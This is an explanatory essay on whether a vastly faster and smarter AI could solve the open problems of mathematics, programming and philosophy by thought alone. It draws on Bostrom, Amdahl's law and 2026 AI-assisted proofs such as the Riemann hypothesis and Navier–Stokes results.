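# What a much faster and smarter AI could solve by thought alone in mathematics, programming and philosophy

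## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Most work in mathematics, programming and philosophy needs no laboratory, because people can both do it and check it by thinking. This raises the question of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) that thinks a million times faster than a human, and better, could settle everything still open in these fields without observing the world outside its computer. The question was long a matter of speculation, but in 2026 AI systems began to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the AI-assisted proof of that conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers as the point where AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

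The three fields pose quite different kinds of problem, and one example from each makes the difference easier to see.

One unsolved problem in mathematics is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. For example, 8 is 3 + 5 and 100 is 3 + 97. The conjecture goes back to a letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler, which MathWorld's *Goldbach Conjecture* dates to June 7, 1742. Euler was certain it was true but could not prove it, and nobody else had proved it by November 2026, when Explaining Science (2019) last updated its page. Computers have tested every even number up to four million trillion (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) and found no exception, but there are infinitely many even numbers, so a larger one could still be an exception.

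In programming, suppose a team writes the software for an insulin pump and wants to be sure it will never crash, whatever buttons the patient presses and whatever the sensor reports. The team can test a million sequences of inputs, but as with Goldbach's conjecture, an untested one could still fail. A proof would cover every sequence, but it would depend on the team having described the pump correctly.

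The philosophical example is whether a future person's life can be weighed against a present person's. A government has enough money either to treat one dying patient today or to seal a radioactive waste store that would otherwise kill one person two hundred years from now. Its experts could agree on every cost and radiation dose and still disagree about which to choose.

### What counts as thought alone

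Thought alone means reasoning and computing with information the AI already has, without making new observations, running experiments or asking anyone questions. The definition doesn't limit how long the AI thinks or how much hardware it uses.

Studying existing data counts as thought alone. If an AI searches ten years of archived telescope images and finds a comet that everyone missed, it has found the comet by thought alone, because the telescope recorded the images before the AI began thinking. The same goes for old laboratory notebooks and published papers.

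Running a computation also counts as thought alone, including the check of Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The program and its input fix what a working computer will print, and a sufficiently patient person could get the same result with a pencil, even though starting a program and waiting for its output can look like doing an experiment. Simulations count for the same reason, but they depend on their programmers' assumptions. A simulated drug trial works out what follows from assumptions about the body, and if one of them is false, running the simulation will not reveal it.

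Taking a new measurement, even reading a thermometer once, is an observation and does not count as thought alone. Running the insulin pump's software on a real pump to see how the motor behaves is also an observation, but running it on a software model of the pump is a computation. Asking people is excluded too, so the AI cannot ask the pump's buyers what they want it to do when the battery runs low, or poll the public on how much future lives matter. It can consult its own judgement about a moral case and everything philosophers have already published about theirs.

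### A faster mind, more minds, a better mind

"More thought" can mean several things, three of which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and improves by adding minds or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, but need not be faster than humans at the work they can do.

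Speed is the easiest of these to quantify. A mind sped up a million-fold does a million days of thinking, or about 2,700 years, in one day of outside time.

| Time outside | Thinking time at a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 8 hours | 913 years |
| 1 day | 2,738 years |
| 1 year | 1,000,000 years |

Bostrom rounds the eight-hour figure up to a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, in a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. If anything, the rounded figure is too low, because the fast mind does not stop to sleep. It could do about 12,000 working years of work in one outside day, counting a human working year as about 2,000 hours. The 284 calendar years since Goldbach's letter would fit into two and a half hours.

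Whether a million is a realistic number is less clear. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, put the speed advantage of an artificial neuron over a biological one at a million. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a book on AI risk, gives a more cautious calculation. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If reproducing one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human. By the same arithmetic, at a billion switches a second, a million-fold speed-up leaves room for only ten operations in a row per firing. These are estimates of what the hardware would permit, and are little guide to how fast any existing AI thinks.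 The uncertainty hardly matters here, because a million is a generous assumption, and a problem that an AI couldn't solve by thought alone with that speed-up would also defeat it with a smaller one.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-like mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, so speed alone may not help much. The analogy is weaker for mathematics, because humans, unlike dogs, already prove theorems and write down partial results for others to build on. A fast human-like mind should therefore get at least as far as human mathematicians would have got in a few thousand years. But there may be problems that no amount of human-quality thinking can solve, and those would need a better mind.

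Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend its first few centuries designing a better one. In the guide's terms, the three forms have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at to begin with.

Adding minds works well when a task splits into independent parts. Computers can check Goldbach's conjecture by each taking a separate range of numbers, but a long proof can hardly be split if every step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A possible exception is that groups bring a variety of approaches, but the guide mostly dismisses this because one fast mind could try those approaches in turn.

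There is some rough evidence that adding minds brings sharply diminishing returns. One commenter on the guide estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed this on scientists being unable to keep up with each other's work. A physicist who had worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments get done first, and that each new one in the field had been much harder than the last. The estimate rests on unpublished counts, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The cause of the decline matters more here, because one very fast mind with a good memory would largely avoid a communication problem. But if the easy problems get solved first, that mind would run into the same increasing difficulty as everyone else, only sooner.

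Granting the AI all three advantages at once is fairest to the idea. Even then, the outside world doesn't speed up. An AI that emails a question and gets the answer an hour later has waited 114 subjective years. This is roughly Kevin Kelly's objection to thinkism, his term for the belief that more intelligence is enough to solve problems.

### Axioms, proofs, algorithms and proof checkers

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, as a starting point. A standard axiom of arithmetic is that *a* × (*b* + *c*) = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* for all numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. A proof is a finite chain of steps, each following from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. A theorem is a statement that has a proof.

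For example, a short proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even. An even number is by definition twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*. By the axiom, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, whereas the Goldbach check, though long, covers only finitely many cases.

An algorithm is a list of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement. For example, an algorithm can test Goldbach's conjecture on an even number *n* greater than 2 by going through the primes from 2 up to half of *n* and stopping as soon as *n* minus the prime is itself prime. For 100, it tries 2 and moves on, because 98 is not prime, then tries 3 and stops, because 97 is. If it ran out of primes, *n* would refute the conjecture.

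This algorithm settles any single even number. Repeating it for 4, 6, 8 and so on would eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but if none exists, the search never ends and never proves the conjecture. A million-fold speed-up would at best take the same search a million times as far in the same time, to around 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, leaving infinitely many even numbers unchecked. To prove the conjecture, a fast mind would have to use its time to look for an argument.

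A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, one precise enough for a machine to read. The best-known is Lean. Given a formal version of the proof about even numbers, Lean would accept the step from 2*m* + 2*n* to 2(*m* + *n*). It would reject a step from 2*m* + 2*n* to 2*mn*. When *m* = 1 and *n* = 3, for example, 2*m* + 2*n* is 8 but 2*mn* is 6. Checking a proof takes no insight into why it works, so a program can check proofs far too long for a person to check. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines long, and Yates reports that it had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean by the day after its release.

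The checker establishes that a conclusion follows from whatever its users supply. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes* presented a proof by the model GPT-6 Astra that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie at most 186 apart. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains that the Lean version assumes two established estimates and some numerical bounds that a separate program had checked, and Lean confirmed that the result follows from these. People also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

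The same proof checker can check whether the insulin pump's software meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. But people have not agreed on axioms that the checker could use to decide how the government should choose between a present life and a future one.

### What "all open problems" could mean

The phrase has several readings, and they do not get the same answer.

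Solving a field could mean answering every question now on somebody's list. In mathematics, the Clay Mathematics Institute published seven prize problems in 2000, and the website erdosproblems.com catalogues around 1,000 questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao put the number of Erdős problems solved by September 2025 at about 380, and roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by both. A refutation solves a problem as fully as a proof does. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how an OpenAI model settled a 1946 conjecture in May 2026 by finding a counterexample. Such lists are finite, so length alone could not stop a fast AI from finishing one, and whether it could finish depends on the individual problems. Philosophers could draw up their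 own list, but they would have trouble agreeing on when a question had been solved.

"All" could also mean every question that anyone could pose. There are infinitely many of these, but a single proof can settle infinitely many questions, as the little theorem about even numbers does. Some infinite families of questions have no such shortcut. For example, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program ever stops running. An AI is itself a program, so on this reading the answer is no, at any speed.

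Most people who say "all" probably mean every question worth asking, which excludes trivia such as a particular far-off digit of pi. This reading is the hardest to pin down, partly because answers produce new questions. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes lie less than 70 million apart, he settled whether any finite bound existed, and mathematicians immediately asked how low it could go. They lowered it to 4,680, then 600, then 246. GPT-6 Astra's bound of 186 followed in August 2026, and *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript by the same model working from prompts by Romyar Sharifi, appeared within a week. None of these bounds proves the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 and is the question most people cared about in the first place.

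If each answer raises, on average, more than one new question that people care about, a faster mind makes the number of open questions grow faster. If each answer raises fewer than one, a fast enough mind could in principle answer them all, provided thought alone can answer them. No one seems to have measured which is true of mathematics, let alone programming or philosophy.

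## The argument that thinking is all these fields need

The argument that an AI could finish these fields by thought alone has four premises:

1. The inputs to mathematics, programming and philosophy are already available.
2. What is missing is thought.
3. Machine thought can become faster, more plentiful and better.
4. Enough of it reaches every answer.

The view Kelly calls thinkism is roughly the same argument applied to every field, including medicine and physics. The argument is much more plausible when restricted to mathematics, programming and philosophy, which need no laboratory.

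Goldbach's conjecture fits the first two premises very well. The axioms of arithmetic, the definition of a prime and every paper on the problem would fit on one hard disk. Mathematicians lack only a proof or disproof, and finding one is a matter of thinking. The insulin pump fits less well, because its buyers may never have written down what they want it to do. The government choosing between the dying patient and the waste store could have every relevant fact and still need something besides thought, such as a decision about whose interests count for more.

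### Bostrom's weaker versions

The argument owes a lot to Nick Bostrom, although he defended a weaker claim. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* holds that a superintelligence could do ethics better than humans "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He means that it would answer moral questions more accurately insofar as they have correct answers that people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. He says the same about policy, where the question is often what results a measure would have.

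A lot depends on that condition. If reasoning can find a correct choice between the patient and the waste store, a better reasoner should find it more reliably. Otherwise, the paper gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would settle the question. As a partial solution, Bostrom suggests that people who are unsure how to value an outcome could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have valued it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This replaces a question about value with a prediction about a person. But an AI limited to thought would have to base the prediction on what it already knew about that person, and its predictions for two people might conflict.

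The paper also comes close to asserting the fourth premise, that enough thought answers every question. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. But this allows for problems it could only help to solve, and his examples, such as disease and poverty, assume a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which would do much more than think.

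Bostrom returned to the subject in the last chapter of his 2014 book, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important but didn't. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length and defends it to his fellow mathematicians. Bostrom argues that a discovery only makes information available earlier, so its value lies in having the answer sooner. If more capable thinkers are coming, they can take on the eternal questions, and some of today's best minds should work on more urgent problems, above all making sure that those successors exist and are competent. *Superintelligence 29*, from the same reading group as the guide to the forms of superintelligence, describes this as choosing time-sensitive problems over timeless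 ones. Bostrom adds in a footnote that he doesn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

In mathematics, his forecast has held up well. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Yates describes came in 2026, twelve years after the book. By Bostrom's accounting, someone who proved it in 2016 would have brought the answer forward by about ten years, which is valuable only if people had an urgent use for it in that time.

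Haggstrom noticed an odd consequence of this accounting. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, on the same day. Suppose that without either team the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither paper alone brought the proof forward, because the other team had one anyway, so each paper counts for nothing but the two together count for ten years. This makes it awkward to assign credit, but it doesn't weaken the advice to defer, which depends on when the answer arrives and not on who finds it.

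He also considered whether mathematics might be valuable because humans do it, but rejected the idea as arbitrary. A commenter disagreed, arguing that mathematicians are trying to understand structures and that theorems are a by-product. If the commenter is right, an AI could prove every theorem on the list and still leave part of mathematicians' work undone.

Deferring the eternal questions makes sense as long as the successors are better at them than we are, even if they can't answer every one. So someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote in 2003 and 2014 and still reject the fourth premise.

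### Whether faster thought, or more of it, is better thought

Vinge doubted that a dog that thought very fast would ever arrive at a human insight. Walsh (2016) used this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to argue against expecting runaway growth in machine intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

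Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has done the experiment. He argued that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one, and might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He compared it to the Intel 286, an old processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. But this comparison assumes that the processor already has a program for recognising speech. Speed helps when a method exists but is slow, and the two disagree about whether a dog has such a method for chess.

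The dispute matters less for mathematics than it did in 2017, because AI systems now prove theorems that people could not. It still matters for philosophy, where some problems may require concepts that a given kind of mind cannot form. Philosophers call this possibility cognitive closure.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter separated speed from intelligence more carefully. If a mind and its surroundings both speed up by the same factor, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but from its own point of view new information arrives more and more slowly. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much a mind can do with a limited amount of information. How soon a fast mind would reach that limit depends on whether the inputs are already available, which is the first premise. An AI working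 on Goldbach's conjecture doesn't need new information from outside, so the slow arrival of information wouldn't hold it back.

There may also be a limit to how good a mind can be. Hutter points out that anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and after that they can play faster but not more intelligently. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play would take far too much computation, so players still have plenty of room to improve. Hutter doubted that humans were already near the top for intelligence in general, though he could not rule it out. The results of 2026 suggest that humans were not near the top in mathematics, at least.

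"Better" may not have a single meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so two equally reasonable scoring systems could give the same AI quite different scores for general intelligence. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to odd mistakes even in fields where it excels.

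One reply is that the argument only needs an AI that is better at mathematics, programming and philosophy, not at everything. An AI with poor manual dexterity could still prove Goldbach's conjecture. This seems right, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one type of task. An AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would be good at weighing a present life against a future one, so the third premise needs separate support in each field.

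The cheapest way to get more thought is to add more minds. Bostrom observed in the 2003 paper that once one artificial mind exists, copying it costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. But copies can't work simultaneously on steps that depend on one another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so extra people mostly wait, even if the total work is the same.

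They also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave language models a fixed amount of text in which to work on mathematics questions. The models did better with longer chains of reasoning than with many separate attempts and a majority vote. The theoretical argument concerns only the worst cases of a problem, which may be rarer in practice, and it relies on an assumption about computation that most experts believe but nobody had proved when they wrote. It also leaves room for copies to help, since each could try a different approach to the same theorem.

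*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a blog post, roughly estimates the loss. It compares imaginary companies, assuming that output grows as the number of workers to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers, and to the power 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The first step multiplies output by about 3.1 and the second by about 3.2, so a company with 250 times as many workers produces about ten times as much. These exponents are guesses, but if they are roughly right, most of the extra workers add very little.

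A faster mind finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner, while extra copies don't help because each step has to wait for the one before. Multiplying speed by the number of copies hides this difference. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replaced every employee. The copies would do 900 times as much intellectual labour, but they would finish a single chain of dependent steps only 30 times as fast. A million-fold speed-up therefore supports the argument much more strongly than a million copies would.

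### Whether enough thought reaches every answer

Walsh also objected that returns may diminish. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and improves itself repeatedly, but each gain is half the size of the last: ½, then ¼, then ⅛. Even if it kept improving forever, its intelligence would never more than double.

Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + …, which eventually passes any number. He is right about the mathematics, but the series grows extremely slowly. It reaches only about 14.4 after a million terms and takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>43</sup> terms to pass 100. An AI that improved at this rate would have no ceiling, but it would soon stop making noticeable progress. Yampolskiy also suggested that a smarter AI might find bigger improvements. That would help his case more if it were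 true, but the harmonic series is not evidence for it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) collected evidence on which pattern is realistic. Like the graphene physicist, he thinks the easy discoveries get made first, no matter who is looking. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them. However, both examples depend on laboratories and factories, so they may be weak evidence of how quickly ideas run out in pure mathematics.

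Thorstad's evidence on computing is more relevant. He reports that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. If thinking behaves the same way, each doubling of thought improves performance by the same amount. A million-fold increase is about twenty doublings, so it would produce about twenty of these equal gains, which may or may not be enough to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

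Thorstad was arguing against the idea that AI will quickly improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote, defends that idea against recent critics, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth could occur. Their disagreement is mainly about whether and when a vastly superhuman AI will exist. The argument here assumes that one exists, so it depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Diminishing returns would prevent the AI from finishing a finite list of problems only if its total progress had a ceiling, as in Walsh's example, and some problem lay above it.

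Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer every case, and Walsh notes that no increase in performance changes this. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that an AI can be superintelligent without solving such problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That is a good defence of superintelligence, but it is inconsistent with the fourth premise if "every answer" means the answer to every question anyone could pose.

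### When part of the work is not thinking

The points above concern how much thinking an AI can do and how much progress that thinking produces. The first premise, that the inputs are already available, raises a different problem, which a simple formula makes clear.

Suppose that a fraction *s* of the time a task takes is not thinking, and that an AI does the thinking *k* times faster. If the task used to take one unit of time, the part that is not thinking still takes *s*, and the thinking now takes (1 − *s*)/*k*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

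overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who wrote in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer.

For example, suppose a programmer takes 100 days to produce the insulin pump's software, 99 of them thinking and one testing it on a real pump, so *s* is 1%. A million-fold speed-up in thinking cuts the 99 days to 8.6 seconds, but the test still takes a day, so the whole job is only 99.99 times faster. Making the AI a thousand times faster again would save less than nine seconds.

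| Share of the task that is not thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | If thinking is a million times faster | If thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |
| 0.0001% | 999 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last row matches an estimate for aviation in Duraisamy (2025), *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds that industry back. The rest includes retraining pilots and replacing fleets, so even a perfect AI would speed the industry up only about 1.4 times. Mathematics belongs near the top of the table, but it stays there only if almost all the work is thinking. To keep even half of a million-fold gain, everything else must take no more than a millionth of the original time,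 or about seven seconds in a working year of 2,000 hours.

A better mind could also reduce *s* itself. One point in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI research, is that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for being unable to run them faster. If a modest improvement in judgement let the AI design an equally informative pump test that took a tenth of a day, the overall speed-up would rise from about 100 to about 1,000, a far larger gain than any further increase in thinking speed could bring.

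Computation can also be the part that does not speed up. Most of the researchers' work in Forethought's scenario looks like pure thinking, but finding better algorithms often means running machine-learning experiments that need a lot of computing power. Forethought concluded that the supply of computing power would probably limit progress even with 900 times the labour. Similarly, a mathematician's month-long computer search still takes a month if the AI thinks faster but the computer is the same. Such computations count as thought alone, so they delay an answer but do not prevent the AI from reaching it.

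A missing observation is worse, because the formula applies only if somebody eventually runs the test on the real pump. An AI limited to thought can't run it, so if the job really requires the test, the AI never finishes, however small *s* is.

This is why the argument depends most on the first premise. Suppose people have overestimated the AI's speed, and it thinks only a thousand times faster than a human rather than a million. It could still do 284 years of thinking, the time since Goldbach's letter, in about 104 days instead of two and a half hours. But if the pump's software depends on what its buyers want when the battery runs low, and nobody has asked them, even an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human is no closer to knowing what they want.

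## What AI has proved in mathematics, and what is still open

Mathematics is the fairest test of the argument, because almost everything a mathematician needs is already written down and a proof checker can verify whether a proof is valid. Between July and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades and one that had been open for 167 years, but they failed on most of the problems people gave them.

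### Examples that nobody had found

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that a map made of polynomials can be undone by another map made of polynomials whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse, which subtracts the square of the second coordinate from the first, is also made of polynomials.

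In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions three and above, which leaves the two-dimensional case open. In 1998 Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on his list of 18 problems for the next century. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of discovery rates in several fields, it was the only one of the 18 that AI had helped to solve by August. Such a counterexample is much easier to check than to find. The checker computes the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means that it has no inverse.

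Epoch AI, a research group that collects unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, provisionally credits AI with another find of this kind, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which a team of three people and Claude reported in August. The matrix is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The number of ways to fill the grid has more than 134,000 digits, and a million-fold speed-up would be equivalent to making that number only six digits shorter. Nobody could have found the matrix by trying grids in turn, so the team must have narrowed the search by reasoning about the form such a grid would take.

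### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example because the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blow-up, and it happens in simpler equations. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square. After *t* seconds it equals 1/(1 − *t*), which is 2 after 0.5 seconds and 10 after 0.9 seconds, and at one second it no longer has a value. In a real fluid, internal friction might always prevent blow-up.

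On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it does not, both in writing and in Lean. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, but any chain of dependent steps had to fit into the 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost at $10 million or more and says that several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts. So large numbers of copies can be useful on a hard problem, although nobody has said whether 1,000 agents would have been enough.

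The proof lets an external force push the fluid. The official problem allows this, but critics thought that designing a force to cause the blow-up exploited a loophole. According to the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, said in September that it appeared to be solved.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just announced related results, also with a force and with a lot of help from AI. These covered several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Tao (2026) explains that they extended a method by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa that builds the flow in rounds. Each round adds small, rapidly varying ripples, which the more slowly varying parts of the flow amplify exponentially. When the ripples dominate, the next round begins.

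On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that blow-up can happen without any force, which removes the critics' objection. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy, which experts had thought might work. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous estimate of the error then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The written proof and a Lean version are public, though Tao thinks the written proof needs more work. According to 陳, the proof's central computation was still not public on 29 November, so other people could not rerun it.

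### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below a large number *x*, and how far off it can be depends on the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …, and it extends in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, all in the vertical strip where the real part lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all lie on the centre line of the strip, where the real part is ½. If so, the formula is off by at most about √*x*, ignoring smaller factors. For example, there are about 1.8 ×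 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>, and the error would be at most about 10<sup>12</sup>, less than one part in ten billion.

In August, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to prove it. This first attempt failed, but Claude produced a smaller new result. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above ⅞. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip, whereas this proof excluded them from a quarter of it. The result limits the error below 10<sup>24</sup> to roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, or one part in 18, which is a far weaker limit than the full hypothesis gives.

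The quasi-Riemann proof is good evidence for the argument's first two premises, that the inputs are available and only thought is missing. The number theorist Alexander Dunn told Quanta Magazine for *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the proof was a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. These ideas were already in the literature, but nobody had put them together, and mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts.

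Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) outlines the method. Sergei Stepanov had earlier proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of "many times over". Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry information from one group of symmetries to another.

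The proof consists only of Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because an attempt to write it out in prose ran past 250,000 pages. Within two days, several groups had checked it independently. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge had not written it to suit his proof.
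2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted every step. This makes it very unlikely that the proof exploits a bug in one of them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the code has 175,187 files and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the checkers went through the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes. The proof also covers a generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The hypothesis is true, but a proof that nobody has read from beginning to end may not give mathematicians what they wanted.

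It is less clear how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge proposed the initial strategy, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his expertise played a major role in repeated attempts with Claude. So the AI had help that the definition of thought alone excludes. But the help was mostly mathematical reasoning, not new observations, so a better AI might have done that reasoning itself. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with a problem about a symmetry group called M<sub>23</sub>. One of the solvers thought it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added "human + AI" to its categories.

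### How often AI succeeds

A list of famous successes gives little indication of how often AI fails. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had tried.

In its October release, OpenAI reported giving a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

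| Outcome | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special case solved | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other published result | 37 | 0.9% |
| Nothing published | 3,628 | 90.7% |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems. Some of the papers contained mistakes, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

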